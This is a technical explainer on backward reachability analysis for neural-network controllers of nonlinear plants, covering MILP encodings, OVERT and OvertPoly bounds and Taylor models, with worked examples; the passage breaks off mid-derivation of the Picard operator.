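# Backward reachability for neural network controllers of nonlinear systems

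## The problem, and what a nonlinear plant changes

Backward reachability analysis is a method for proving where a controlled system can and cannot end up. The analyst picks a set of states, such as all the positions in which a drone touches a wall, and computes the earlier states from which the system moves into that set. A drone that starts anywhere else will not hit the wall within the number of time steps the computation covers. Control engineers have long had such tools for hand-designed controllers, but most of these tools do not work for neural networks, which are functions with many numerical weights set by training. Since about 2021, a small literature has developed on how to replace them.

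Neural networks already recover quadrotors from aggressive manoeuvres and move robots over varied terrain. However, as Rober, Katz and colleagues point out in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), the usual training procedures do not give the safety guarantees that engineers can often derive for classical controllers. Running the system from many starting points is common in industry and finds failures, but a finite number of trials cannot prove that no failure exists, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues note in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

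### Plant, controller and loop

The physical system that someone wants to steer is the *plant*. Its *state* x is a list of numbers, say the position and velocity of a vehicle. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the plant receives a control input u, say an acceleration, and moves to the next state

x' = p(x, u).

The plant is linear when p(x, u) = Ax + Bu + c, where the matrices A and B and the vector c are fixed. (Strictly, this is affine, but most authors say linear.) A car whose motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading is a nonlinear plant, and so is any system whose dynamics include a product of two state variables.

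The *controller* is a neural network π that computes the control input from the state, u = π(x). Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function to every entry of the result, though the last layer usually has no activation. The most common activation in this work is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), whose graph consists of two straight pieces. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the state space divides into regions with flat sides and u is a different affine function of x in each region.

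Plant and controller together form a *neural feedback loop*,

x' = f(x) = p(x, π(x)).

The analyst also supplies an *operating region* X, a set of states assumed to contain every possible earlier state. Rober, Katz and colleagues explain that backward analysis needs this region because a target set that describes an obstacle does not limit the vehicle's speed on arrival, and a vehicle moving absurdly fast could have come from very far away. An operating region with a speed limit excludes such cases. Any proof that uses X is valid only where this assumption holds.

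### Target, backprojection and backreachable sets

The *target set* T is the set whose predecessors the analyst wants, either an unsafe set or a goal. The *backprojection set* contains all states that this particular controller sends into T in a given number of steps. For one step it is

P(T) = {x in X : p(x, π(x)) in T}.

A state is in the t-step backprojection set if t applications of f take it into T. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) defines the set using exactly t steps, so a proof that a system avoids an obstacle for ten steps must show that the system starts outside all ten backprojection sets and outside the obstacle.

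The *backreachable set* ignores the controller and keeps only the control limits. If U is the set of allowed control inputs, then

R(T) = {x in X : p(x, u) in T for some u in U}.

When a car approaches a parked lorry, the backreachable set contains every state from which some allowed steering input would lead to a crash, while the backprojection set contains only the states from which the network's own steering would. If the network's output π(x) respects the input limits, it is one of the allowed inputs, so the backreachable set contains the backprojection set. Two extra ReLU layers at the end of a network can enforce box-shaped limits exactly, so this condition is easy to meet. The backreachable set is usually far too large to be a useful answer, but an algorithm can bound it without analysing the network, which gives a first region in which to look for the backprojection set.

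Terminology varies between papers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses "backward reachable set" for the states that reach the target under the specific network, called the backprojection set above. Several other groups do the same. Readers comparing set sizes across papers have to check which of the two sets was measured.

Both sets are hard to compute exactly for realistic networks, so algorithms return approximations that are guaranteed to err in only one direction. An *outer set* contains the whole backprojection set, so if the target is an obstacle, a system that starts outside the outer set cannot enter the obstacle at that step. An *inner set* contains only states that are certain to reach the target, so if the target is a goal, a system that starts inside the inner set will reach it.

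With wind or other disturbances, one state has many possible successors. The FABRIC paper therefore separates states that *may* reach the target, under some disturbance, from states that *must* reach it, under every disturbance. A proof of avoidance has to cover every state that may reach the target, while a proof of arrival can count only those that must. The group's outline of January 2026 still used the "must" definition for both. Taken literally, that would leave out of an avoidance proof any state that hits the obstacle in some winds and misses it in others. The definitions above assume no disturbances, in which case the two sets are the same.

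Most verification of neural feedback loops works forwards from the initial states. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) describes a case where this fails. A robot starts in a small region in front of an obstacle, and its exact position determines whether the network steers it above or below the obstacle. Many forward methods store the reachable positions as one convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set therefore has to include both routes and the obstacle between them, so the method reports a possible collision that cannot happen. A backward computation starts at the obstacle and finds that no state in the starting region leads there. In the ideal case, where the network always avoids the obstacle, the true backprojection set is empty, and an algorithm that detects this can stop early.

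### Why a network cannot be run backwards

For a classical system, backward reachability is often no harder than forward reachability, because a change of variables turns one into the other. This no longer works with a neural network in the loop. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons.

The ReLU loses information because it maps every z ≤ 0 to 0. A neuron with output 0 could have had the input −0.1 or −1,000, so the set of candidate inputs can be unbounded. This property is useful to network designers, and *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) describes it as an efficient way for a network to ignore differences that should not matter. Some activations avoid the problem, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, so each output corresponds to exactly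 one input.

Even then, the weight matrices may not be invertible. A square matrix may be singular, meaning it sends some nonzero vector to zero, and a matrix that maps six state variables to two control inputs always does this. Many different states then produce the same u, so u alone does not determine the state.

None of this makes the set of earlier states undefined. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, show how to compute it exactly for a ReLU network on its own. Consider first an affine map y = Wx + b and a polyhedron of outputs, that is, all y that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities Cy ≤ d. The inputs that land in the polyhedron are those with

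CWx ≤ d − Cb.

The formula multiplies by W and never inverts it, so it also works for a matrix with no inverse, such as the one-row, two-column W = (−0.46, 0.32). With b = 2 and outputs between 2 and 3, it gives 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1, an infinitely long band in the plane. For the ReLU, the algorithm goes through each combination of active and inactive neurons in a layer and collects the pieces. The difficulty is that there can be too many pieces. For k layers of n neurons, the bound is of the order of 2^(kn), which is about a trillion for two layers of 20 neurons.

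The pieces need not form a simple shape together either. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) gives a small example. The network multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), applies ReLU, subtracts the second entry from the first and applies ReLU again. The inputs (−1, 1) and (1, 3) both give 1, but their midpoint (0, 2) gives 2. So even with two hidden neurons, the set of inputs with output 1 is not convex. Albool and Shoukry (2026) observe in *BernBRS* that for larger networks the true set is often in many separate pieces. Exact methods have mostly been applied to piecewise affine networks.

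Methods for feedback loops get around inversion by treating the earlier state as an unknown. They write down the conditions

u = π(x), x' = p(x, u), x' in T, x in X,

and ask a solver for the smallest and the largest value of each coordinate of x. These values are the sides of a box that contains the backprojection set. The network stands in the conditions in its ordinary direction, from x to u, so the software that researchers have built for bounding a network's outputs remains usable. What the solver can do with the conditions depends on their form, and here the plant matters.

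### The linear case

Suppose that the plant is linear and the target is a *polytope*, a bounded polyhedron, with inequalities Hx' ≤ h. Substituting x' = Ax + Bu + c gives

HAx + HBu ≤ h − Hc.

This is a linear constraint on the pair (x, u). The matrix A may be singular, since the calculation never inverts it. If the operating region and the control limits are also polytopes, finding the extreme values of x is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers find the true optimum of such problems quickly, even with thousands of variables.

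The condition u = π(x) remains an obstacle because it is not linear. Rober, Everett and How handle it in two passes. In the first pass, they drop the network and require only that u lies in U. Two linear programs per state coordinate then give a box around the backreachable set. Over that box, the existing tool CROWN computes two affine functions of x that bound the network's output from below and above. In the second pass, these bounds replace u = π(x), and two more linear programs per coordinate give the final box. The true control input always lies between the bounds, so the final box is an outer set.

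As a one-dimensional example, let x' = x + u and u = ReLU(1 − x), with states in [0, 2], inputs in [0, 1] and target [1.44, 1.96]. The first pass allows any input in [0, 1], so x can range from 0.44 (with u = 1) to 1.96 (with u = 0). Over this interval, the controller's output lies between 0 and the straight line that falls from 0.56 at the left end to 0 at the right end. In the second pass, x plus this line must be at least 1.44, which requires x ≥ 1.137, so the outer set is about [1.137, 1.96]. The true backprojection set is [1.44, 1.96], because the loop sends every state up to 1 to exactly 1 and leaves higher states unchanged. The states between 1.137 and 1.44 are false alarms caused entirely by the loose bounds on the network.

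More computation can remove them. A *mixed-integer linear program*, or MILP, is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a variable d that is either 0 or 1 can select a piece of the ReLU. Write z = 1 − x, which lies between −1 and 1 here. The constraints

u ≥ 0, u ≥ z, u ≤ d, u ≤ z + 1 − d

force u = z when d = 1 and u = 0 when d = 0. Together they describe the ReLU exactly. With d = 1 the loop gives x' = 1, which misses the target, so the solver discards that case. With d = 0 it finds [1.44, 1.96]. Every neuron whose sign is uncertain needs its own d, and in the worst case each one doubles the number of cases. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, prove that for a linear plant and a ReLU controller this kind of description captures the whole backprojection set without error, and they turn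 the safety question into a MILP whose answer is both necessary and sufficient. With a linear plant, then, the exact answer is available in principle, and the only question is the cost.

### What a nonlinear plant breaks

For a nonlinear p, the condition "p(x, u) lies in T" is no longer a linear constraint on (x, u), and in general its solutions do not form a convex set. One example is a plant that squares its state and ignores the input, x' = x², with target [1, 4]. The earlier states are [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. The solutions of a linear program always form a convex set, and the smallest convex set that contains both intervals is [−2, 2], which includes 0 even though 0 stays at 0 and never reaches the target. The inequality x² ≤ 4 gives the convex interval [−2, 2], but x² ≥ 1 excludes the states between −1 and 1. With two state variables and the condition that x₁² + x₂² lies in [1, 4], the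 earlier states form a ring.

A ReLU network can produce separate pieces even without a nonlinear plant. Forets and Schilling trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to imitate the parabola x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, and then asked which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, far outside the training range. The exact answer was two intervals, [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48]. For the parabola itself the answer is ±[44.72, 45.83], so the network generalised badly but kept one branch on each side. The sets that a ReLU network and a linear plant produce are still finite unions of polytopes, and binary variables can select the pieces. A nonlinear plant can produce a circular ring, which no finite union of polytopes equals. In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and Xu conclude that their exact method does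 not carry over to general nonlinear plants, and they compute outer approximations instead.

When the plant is linear and T, U and X are polytopes, the backreachable set is convex, and the first pass of linear programs finds the tightest possible box around it. A nonlinear plant requires an approximation in that first pass, so the calculation loses precision before it includes the network.

Replacing the plant by its tangent at some point and proceeding as in the linear case gives no guarantee. Take x' = x² with target [1.44, 1.96] and states in [0, 2]. The true set of earlier states is [1.2, 1.4]. The tangent to x² at x = 1 is 2x − 1, and solving with it gives [1.22, 1.48]. This set omits the state 1.21, which moves to 1.4641, inside the target. If the target were an obstacle, a verifier using the tangent would certify 1.21 as safe even though it leads to a collision. A sound method has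 to bound the plant from above and below, so that the true next state is always among those the solver considers. If the bounds are piecewise linear, the problem becomes a MILP.

### From linear to nonlinear plants

The first methods in this line of work were for linear plants. Everett, Habibi and colleagues computed inner sets in 2021, and Rober, Everett and How added outer sets in 2022. Their refinement procedure cut the excess size of the sets by up to 88 per cent on a double integrator, a point mass that the controller accelerates along a line. They also certified a linearised ground robot in a collision scenario where forward tools had failed. Other backward methods addressed narrower problems. According to Rober, Katz and colleagues, one analysed a network that served as a model of the dynamics, and another altered the controller in a preprocessing step that could change its behaviour.

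Rober, Katz and colleagues first extended the earlier method to nonlinear plants in a paper that appeared in 2022 and was published in the *IEEE Open Journal of Control Systems* in 2023. Their method keeps the two passes, but it encloses the plant in piecewise-linear bounds and solves mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) instead of linear programs. According to the FABRIC paper of March 2026, most backward methods still assume a linear plant, and the others tend to scale poorly.

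### A loop small enough to solve by hand

The scalar example

x' = x² + u, u = ReLU(1 − x)

has a curved plant and a ReLU in it and still permits an exact answer. It differs from the linear loop above only in the square. Let the operating region be [0, 2] and the target set [1.44, 1.96]. The ReLU changes pieces at x = 1, so there are two cases.

For x between 0 and 1, the controller outputs 1 − x, and the next state is x² − x + 1 = (x − 0.5)² + 0.75. This ranges from 0.75 at x = 0.5 to 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, so no state in [0, 1] reaches the target.

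For x between 1 and 2 the controller outputs 0, and the next state is x². This lies between 1.44 and 1.96 exactly when x lies between 1.2 and 1.4. The true backprojection set is therefore [1.2, 1.4].

The backreachable set is considerably wider. The controller's output stays between 0 and 1 on the operating region. With these as the control limits, some allowed input reaches the target whenever x² is between 0.44 and 1.96, which means x is between about 0.663 and 1.4. For example, from x = 1, an input of 0.5 would lead to 1.5, which is inside the target, but the controller outputs 0 there, so the state stays at 1.

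The operating region also affects the result. At x = −0.6 the controller outputs 1.6 and the next state is 0.36 + 1.6 = 1.96, which is also inside the target. Over all real numbers, the backprojection set has a second piece, from −0.6 to about −0.331, so the answer [1.2, 1.4] is complete only if the state cannot be negative.

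## Bounding the plant with piecewise-linear functions

In the scalar example, x² is the only term that a mixed-integer linear program cannot express. If we write v for x², the rest of the plant is the linear equation x' = v + u. On the operating region [0, 2], x² always lies between 2x − 1 and 2x, so we can replace the equation v = x² with the linear inequalities 2x − 1 ≤ v ≤ 2x. These bounds are a *relaxation* of the exact function, meaning that every true input-output pair still satisfies them.

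Several backward methods take their bounds from OVERT, an algorithm that Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues presented in *OVERT* (2021; *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2022). OVERT was designed for forward analysis, but its bounds constrain x, u and x' together, so they work equally well when x is the unknown, as in the backward method of Rober and colleagues.

### Splitting the plant into one-variable functions

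A plant with n state variables has n formulas, one for each entry of the next state, and OVERT treats them separately. Within a formula it introduces new variables until every equation is either affine or applies one nonlinear function to one variable. Sidrane and colleagues use the example sin(x² + y − log z), with x, y and z between 1 and 2. The rewriting amounts to

v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, v₄ = sin v₃.

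These equations are still exact. OVERT introduces the approximation by replacing the first, second and fourth with upper and lower bounds. The third is affine, so it stays as it is.

OVERT needs an input interval for each curve it bounds. The user supplies the intervals for x, y and z, and the one for v₃ is computed with interval arithmetic, which combines the extremes of its terms. Here v₁ lies in [1, 4] and v₂ in [0, 0.69], so v₃ lies in about [1.31, 6]. Interval arithmetic treats the terms as if they varied independently. For x − x² with x in [0, 1], it gives [−1, 1], although the true values lie between 0 and 0.25. If the plant then takes the sine of x − x², OVERT bounds the sine over an interval eight times wider than necessary, which makes the bounds looser but still valid.

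The software handles sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm, hyperbolic tangent, powers and reciprocals, which cover many of the plants in classical mechanics. The algorithm only has to bound curves in the plane, regardless of how many state variables the plant has.

### Bounding one curve

On an interval where a function is convex, the chord between the endpoints lies above the function and every tangent lies below it. The reverse is true where the function is concave. OVERT therefore splits the input interval wherever the second derivative changes sign and bounds each part separately.

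For x² on [0, 2], the chord from (0, 0) to (2, 4) gives the upper bound 2x. Its error, 2x − x², is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1. The tangent at the midpoint gives the lower bound 2x − 1. Its error, (x − 1)², is zero at the midpoint and 1 at both ends. The two bounds are parallel lines with a vertical gap of 1.

Sidrane and colleagues prove that a single tangent leaves the smallest area between line and curve when it touches the curve at the midpoint of the interval. The area under a straight line equals the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint. A tangent to a convex function is never above the function at the midpoint, and the tangent drawn at the midpoint equals the function there, so no other tangent has more area beneath it.

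How wrong can a chord be in general? Let f be twice differentiable on an interval [a, b] of width w, and let c be the chord. Pick a point x between a and b and choose the number K so that

f(x) − c(x) = K(x − a)(x − b).

Now consider g(t) = f(t) − c(t) − K(t − a)(t − b). This function is zero at a, at x and at b. Between two zeros of a smooth function its slope is zero somewhere, so g' has at least two zeros and g'' has at least one, at some point s. Since c is a straight line, g''(s) = f''(s) − 2K, which means that K = f''(s)/2. Substituting this gives

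f(x) − c(x) = ½ f''(s)(x − a)(x − b).

The size of (x − a)(x − b) is greatest at the midpoint, where it is w²/4. The error of the chord is therefore at most

w² · max|f''| / 8.

Halving the interval width w divides this limit by four. For x², the second derivative is always 2, so the formula gives w²/4. On [0, 2], the error is 1 with one chord, 0.25 with two equal chords and 0.01 with ten. If the curvature varies a lot over the interval, the limit can be far above the real error, because it uses the largest curvature in the interval.

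The user chooses the number of pieces and OVERT chooses where they meet. For chords, it minimises the total area between the bound and the curve. That area is a sum of trapezoids minus a constant, and setting its derivative with respect to each breakpoint xᵢ to zero gives the condition

f'(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

The slope of the curve at a breakpoint equals the slope of the line joining the two neighbouring breakpoints. For x², the breakpoints are therefore equally spaced. For x³ on [0, 2] with two pieces, the condition is 3x² = 4, so the breakpoint is at about 1.155, nearer to the end where the curve bends more.

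A numerical solver finds these points. Sidrane and colleagues have not proved that the condition always gives a minimum, though it did in every case they tried. Safety does not depend on it, since a chord of a convex function is a valid upper bound wherever its endpoints are, so a badly placed breakpoint only makes the bound looser. The software also shifts every upper bound up and every lower bound down slightly, so that rounding errors cannot push a bound across the curve.

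OVERT makes every bound touch the curve at both ends of each convex or concave part, so that the bounds join where one part meets the next. The single tangent 2x − 1 does not touch the curve at either end of [0, 2]. With two pieces, OVERT would instead use the tangents at the ends, 0 and 4x − 4, which cross at x = 1. The area between these tangents and the curve is 2/3, the same as for the midpoint tangent, so the second piece lets the bounds join but does not reduce the area. Adding the midpoint tangent as a third piece reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.25.

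### Products

A car with speed v and heading θ moves forward by an amount proportional to v·cos θ, which is a product of two quantities that both vary. OVERT turns products into sums using

a·b = exp(log a + log b),

which holds only for positive a and b. Speeds and cosines can be zero or negative, so OVERT first shifts and rescales each factor to lie between ξ and 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive constant.

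Suppose v lies in [1, 2] and θ between 0 and 60 degrees, so that c = cos θ lies in [0.5, 1]. The rescaled factors are a = v − 1 + ξ and b = 2c − 1 + ξ. Solving for v and c and multiplying out gives

v·cos θ = ½ [m + (1 − ξ)(a + b) + (1 − ξ)²], with m = exp(log a + log b).

Everything outside m is affine in a and b. Four one-variable functions (a cosine, two logarithms and an exponential) replace the product, and each has its own upper and lower bounds. Division works the same way, except that the logarithms are subtracted.

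The logarithms are the hardest part to bound tightly. With ξ = 0.1, a single chord for log a over [0.1, 1.1] is too low by up to 0.67, at a ≈ 0.42. After the exponential, the solver may therefore treat a as about half its real size. A smaller ξ makes this worse, because the curve bends most sharply at the left end, where the second derivative is −1/ξ². Using more pieces reduces the error. If each logarithm is accurate to 0.01, the two together change m by about 2 per cent.

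The rewriting also loses correlation between terms. In the real plant, v and θ determine all the intermediate quantities. The relaxation replaces each of the four curves with a band, so the solver may combine the top of one band with the bottom of another if that gives the worst case.

For example, the car's sideways motion is v·sin θ. Suppose that θ ranges from 0 to 90 degrees and the lower bounds on sine and cosine are single chords. At θ = 45 degrees, the relaxation allows each function to be anything from 0.5 up to at least 0.707, its true value. No constraint requires the squares of the sine and cosine to add up to 1, so the solver can set the cosine to 0.5 and the sine to 0.707. The modeled car then points at 45 degrees but moves in a direction of about 55 degrees. The two bounds share the same θ, so the mismatch shrinks as the bands narrow.

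### Turning the bounds into binary variables

A bound with several pieces still has to become part of a MILP. OVERT writes it as a sum of "hat" functions, one for each breakpoint. Each hat equals 1 at its own breakpoint, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring ones and is 0 beyond them. Multiplying each hat by the height of the bound at that point and adding the results gives the whole bound. For x² on [0, 2] with breakpoints 0, 1 and 2, the heights of the chords are 0, 1 and 4, so the upper bound is

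1 · max(0, min(x, 2 − x)) + 4 · max(0, x − 1).

At x = 1.5 this gives 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which is the height of the chord from (1, 1) to (2, 4).

The formula contains only maxima and minima. A minimum can be rewritten as a maximum, since min(p, q) = p − max(p − q, 0), so one encoding serves for the plant's bounds and for the controller's ReLUs. It is the ReLU encoding from the linear example, with general limits l < 0 < u on z in place of −1 and 1. For y = max(z, 0) it reads

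y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d), with d either 0 or 1.

As Sidrane explains in *Solving Difficult Reachability Problems in JuMP.jl*, a talk about the software, each maximum gets its own l and u instead of one large constant for all. This affects speed because a MILP solver starts by letting d take fractional values and then rules them out case by case. At z = 0 with limits −1 and 1, the fractional problem allows y to reach 0.5, although the correct value is 0. With limits −100 and 100, it allows y to reach 50, which leaves the solver far more to rule out.

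A bound of n pieces written with hat functions contains 2n maxima and minima, each of which may need a binary variable, but fewer binary variables are often enough. For a convex function, only the upper bound requires a choice between pieces. The lower bound needs no binary variables, because v ≥ 0, v ≥ 2x − 1 and v ≥ 4x − 4 are linear constraints that can all hold at once.

Once the plant is piecewise linear, methods made for ReLU networks can handle the whole loop. Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with dReal, a solver that accepts nonlinear functions directly. They used both tools on a forward reachability problem, checking whether a pendulum controlled by a network with two layers of 25 neurons stays within a given angle for 25 steps. OVERT took 77 seconds to prove that it does, while dReal had not finished after 12 hours. On TORA, a cart with a rotating weight inside it, OVERT took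 79 seconds and dReal about three and a half hours. Both plants contain just one sine, so it was probably the networks that slowed dReal down.

### Enclosing functions of several variables

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) presents OvertPoly, an algorithm that bounds products such as v·cos θ without splitting them into logarithms. OvertPoly uses OVERT to bound the one-variable parts, such as cos θ, and then combines these bounds into a single enclosure of the product as a function of both v and θ.

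The algorithm places a grid over the (θ, v) plane and stores an upper and a lower value for the function at every grid point. It cuts each grid rectangle into two triangles. Over each triangle, the three upper values determine a plane above the function, and the three lower values determine a plane below it. The *polyhedral enclosure* is the union of the solid pieces between these planes. With more variables, the triangles become tetrahedra or their higher-dimensional counterparts, called simplices.

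To enclose a sum, the algorithm adds the lower values together and the upper values together. For a difference, it subtracts the second function's upper value from the first's lower value to get the lower bound, and the second's lower value from the first's upper value to get the upper bound. For a product, the basic version multiplies the extreme values of both factors over each grid cell to get the cell's lower and upper values. A grid point usually belongs to several cells, so it receives the lowest of their lower values and the highest of their upper values.

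Take the cell with v in [1, 2] and c = cos θ in [0.5, 1]. Multiplying extremes shows only that the product is between 0.5 and 2. A *McCormick envelope* is much tighter. Since v − 1 and c − 0.5 cannot be negative, neither can (v − 1)(c − 0.5), and multiplying out gives the linear bound

v·c ≥ 0.5v + c − 0.5.

The other pairings of lower and upper limits give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. In the middle of the cell, at v = 1.5 and c = 0.75, the bounds place the product between 1 and 1.25, and the true value is 1.125. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two widths, so halving both widths quarters it, as with a chord, whereas the error from multiplying extremes only roughly halves. When Akinwande and colleagues ran five steps of a car model both ways, the envelopes made the final set 56 per cent smaller and increased the running time from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds.

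The MILP expresses the state as a weighted average of the corners of one simplex. Applying the same weights to the stored upper and lower values gives bounds on the output. A binary variable for each simplex selects the one in use, so a 10 by 10 grid needs 200 binary variables. A more compact encoding numbers the simplices in binary and needs only eight, but uses more continuous variables.

The table compares OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the verification software built on OVERT. All the runs are forward analyses, and both tools analyze the same controller in each comparison. The last column gives the volume of the final set.

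| System | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | OvertPoly's set is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.5% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 12.3 s | 110.9 s | 1.5% |
| TORA | 562 s | 984 s | 3.5% |
| Unicycle car | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | 59% |

OvertPoly was faster on every system except the smallest, but its sets were always looser. They were much looser on the car, the only one of the four plants that multiplies two different state variables. This suggests that the treatment of products is the cause, although the car also ran for 50 steps, more than the pendulum or TORA. With newly trained controllers of three sizes, OvertPoly was four to seven times faster on the car, and its sets were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large.

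The difference was larger on a simplified aircraft with six state variables, for which Akinwande and colleagues encoded up to 20 steps in one problem. OVERTVerify had passed three hours by the third step, while OvertPoly stayed under three hours for all 20. But at 20 steps, OVERTVerify's sets were smaller by several orders of magnitude. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that OvertPoly improves on existing tools in both time and precision. Their measurements support the claim about precision against CORA, a tool that passes sets through the loop without a MILP and produced a pendulum set about 35 times larger, but contradict it against OVERT.

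The enclosures also work for backward reachability, because every true input-output pair of an enclosed function is a solution of the MILP. FABRIC (Akinwande et al.) relies on this property to compute outer sets for nonlinear plants.

### A simpler bound with a constant margin

*Special-ordered-set approximations* are an older technique from nonconvex optimisation. They join breakpoints on the curve with straight lines and add the same error margin above and below the lines along the whole interval. The solver selects a line segment by giving each breakpoint a weight, with the rule that at most two breakpoints, which must be neighbours, may have nonzero weights. The technique is named after this rule.

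The constant margin makes the band taller than necessary. For x² with breakpoints a distance h apart, the chords are exact at the breakpoints and too high by at most h²/4 between them. A margin of h²/4 on both sides gives a band of height h²/2 everywhere, while a chord above and a midpoint tangent below are only h²/4 apart. The excess is greater when the curvature varies, because the piece with the largest error sets the margin for every piece. For x³ on [−2, 1.1] with ten equally spaced breakpoints, the chord formula gives a margin of about 0.18 because of the high curvature at the left end. The same margin applies near zero, where the curve is almost straight.

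In return, the description is smaller. Zhang and colleagues counted what each method needs in a hybrid zonotope, a format that describes a union of polytopes using continuous variables (called continuous generators), binary variables and linear equations. For one curve with N breakpoints:

| | Special ordered sets | OVERT |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous generators | 2N + 2 | 4N − 4 |
| Binary variables | N − 1 | N − 1 |
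| Equations | N + 4 | 2N |

With ten breakpoints, this comes to 22 continuous generators compared with 36, and 14 equations compared with 20. OVERT needs only N − 1 binary variables here because Zhang and colleagues give its upper and lower bounds the same breakpoints, so one variable selects a piece of both.

They then used each method to compute backward sets for a Duffing oscillator (a spring whose force includes a cubic term) with a ReLU controller. Both methods used ten breakpoints for the cubic term, and the sets based on OVERT were tighter. The tighter sets seem worth the extra continuous variables, since the number of binary variables, which usually account for most of the computation in a MILP, was the same.

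### Breakpoints, tolerance and region

A user can fix the number of breakpoints directly or fix a tolerance and let it determine the number. By the chord formula, n equal pieces on an interval of width w have an error of at most w²·max|f''|/(8n²). To keep the error below a tolerance ε, it is enough to take

n ≥ w · √(max|f''| / 8ε).

A tolerance four times stricter therefore needs twice as many pieces, and an interval half as wide needs half as many. For x² the numbers of pieces are:

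| Region | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| [0, 1] | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| [1.2, 1.4] | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A curve bounded with a single piece needs no binary variables. With more pieces, each curve needs from one binary variable per piece, with shared breakpoints, to four per piece, if both bounds use hats. A plant may have many curves. The car has two products, v·cos θ and v·sin θ, which OVERT turns into eight curves. With ten pieces each, they need at least 80 binary variables per time step. In OvertPoly, the number of binary variables grows instead with the number of grid cells, which multiplies with every additional variable in a product.

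The tolerance applies to one curve, not the next state. Errors in the logarithms of a product pass through an exponential, as above, and the plant then scales the result. In the car model of Sidrane and colleagues, the products are multiplied by the 0.2 time step, so only a fifth of their error enters the next position.

Extra pieces may slow the solver less than their number suggests. Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces to keep the relative error of every bound below 2 per cent, and found the solver much more sensitive to the network's binary variables than to the plant's. OvertPoly's compact encoding provides indirect support. It grows with roughly the logarithm of the number of simplices instead of the number itself, yet it shortened the running time by only 32 per cent on TORA and 16 per cent on the car. Adding pieces is therefore worth trying early when the plant's bounds are the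 main source of false alarms. Both findings come from a handful of plants with simple nonlinearities, so they may not hold for a plant with dozens of products.

The choice of region has the largest effect on how tight the bounds are. A forward method builds its bounds over the set of states the loop has reached so far, which is often small. In a backward method, the earlier states are still unknown, so Rober and colleagues have to start from the whole operating region. For a single chord on x², the error is 1 over [0, 2] and 0.01 over [1.2, 1.4], the true backprojection set of the scalar example. Backward methods therefore rebuild the bounds once a first calculation has narrowed down the possible states.

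The smaller region must still contain every possible earlier state, because the bounds can fail outside the interval used to build them. For example, the chord of x² over [1.2, 1.4] is 2.6x − 1.68, which is an upper bound on that interval. At x = 1 the chord gives 0.92, which is below the true value of 1.

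## Bounding plants given by differential equations with Taylor models

Piecewise-linear bounds start from a formula for the next state. Many plants come instead as a differential equation

ẋ = g(x, u),

which gives only the rate at which the state changes. A digital controller reads the state every δ seconds, computes u = π(x) and holds that input until the next reading. The next state p(x, u) is the solution of the equation after δ seconds, and most nonlinear equations have no formula for it. A common shortcut is to set x' = x + δ·g(x, u), as if the rate stayed constant for the whole period. The backward method that Akinwande and colleagues outlined in January 2026 does this, so its guarantees hold for the approximate plant and not automatically for the real one. Taylor models can enclose the true solution.

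### A polynomial plus an interval

A *Taylor model* of a function h over a domain D is a polynomial q and an interval I such that h(x) lies in q(x) + I for every x in D. Berz and Makino developed the idea in the 1990s to integrate differential equations with guaranteed error bounds.

The Taylor expansion of x² around x = 1 is 1 + 2(x − 1) + (x − 1)². The first two terms add up to 2x − 1, and on [0, 2] the last term lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

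x² is in 2x − 1 + [0, 1].

A single chord and the midpoint tangent give the same band. With degree 2, the polynomial is x² itself and the interval shrinks to zero.

Software can add and multiply Taylor models without returning to the original functions. For a sum, it adds the polynomials and the intervals. For a product, it multiplies the polynomials and drops the terms above a chosen degree. The new interval is the range of the dropped terms plus every product that involves one of the old intervals. To bound x³ = x·x² on [0, 2] with degree 1, write s = x − 1, so that x = 1 + s and x² is in 1 + 2s + [0, 1]. The polynomials multiply to 1 + 3s + 2s². The dropped term 2s² contributes [0, 2], and x times the interval [0, 1] contributes another [0, 2]. The result is 3x − 2 + [0, 4], which happens to be the tightest interval for that polynomial.

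### Enclosing the solution over one period

Consider the plant ẋ = u − x² with a period of 0.1, where the state and the input both start in [0, 1]. The state cannot leave [0, 1], because ẋ = u ≥ 0 at x = 0 and ẋ = u − 1 ≤ 0 at x = 1. A first guess at the solution after time t, starting from x, is the polynomial x + t(u − x²). We then need an interval that covers its error.

The usual tool is the *Picard operator*, which takes a candidate trajectory y(s) and returns

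x + ∫₀ᵗ g(y(s), u) ds.

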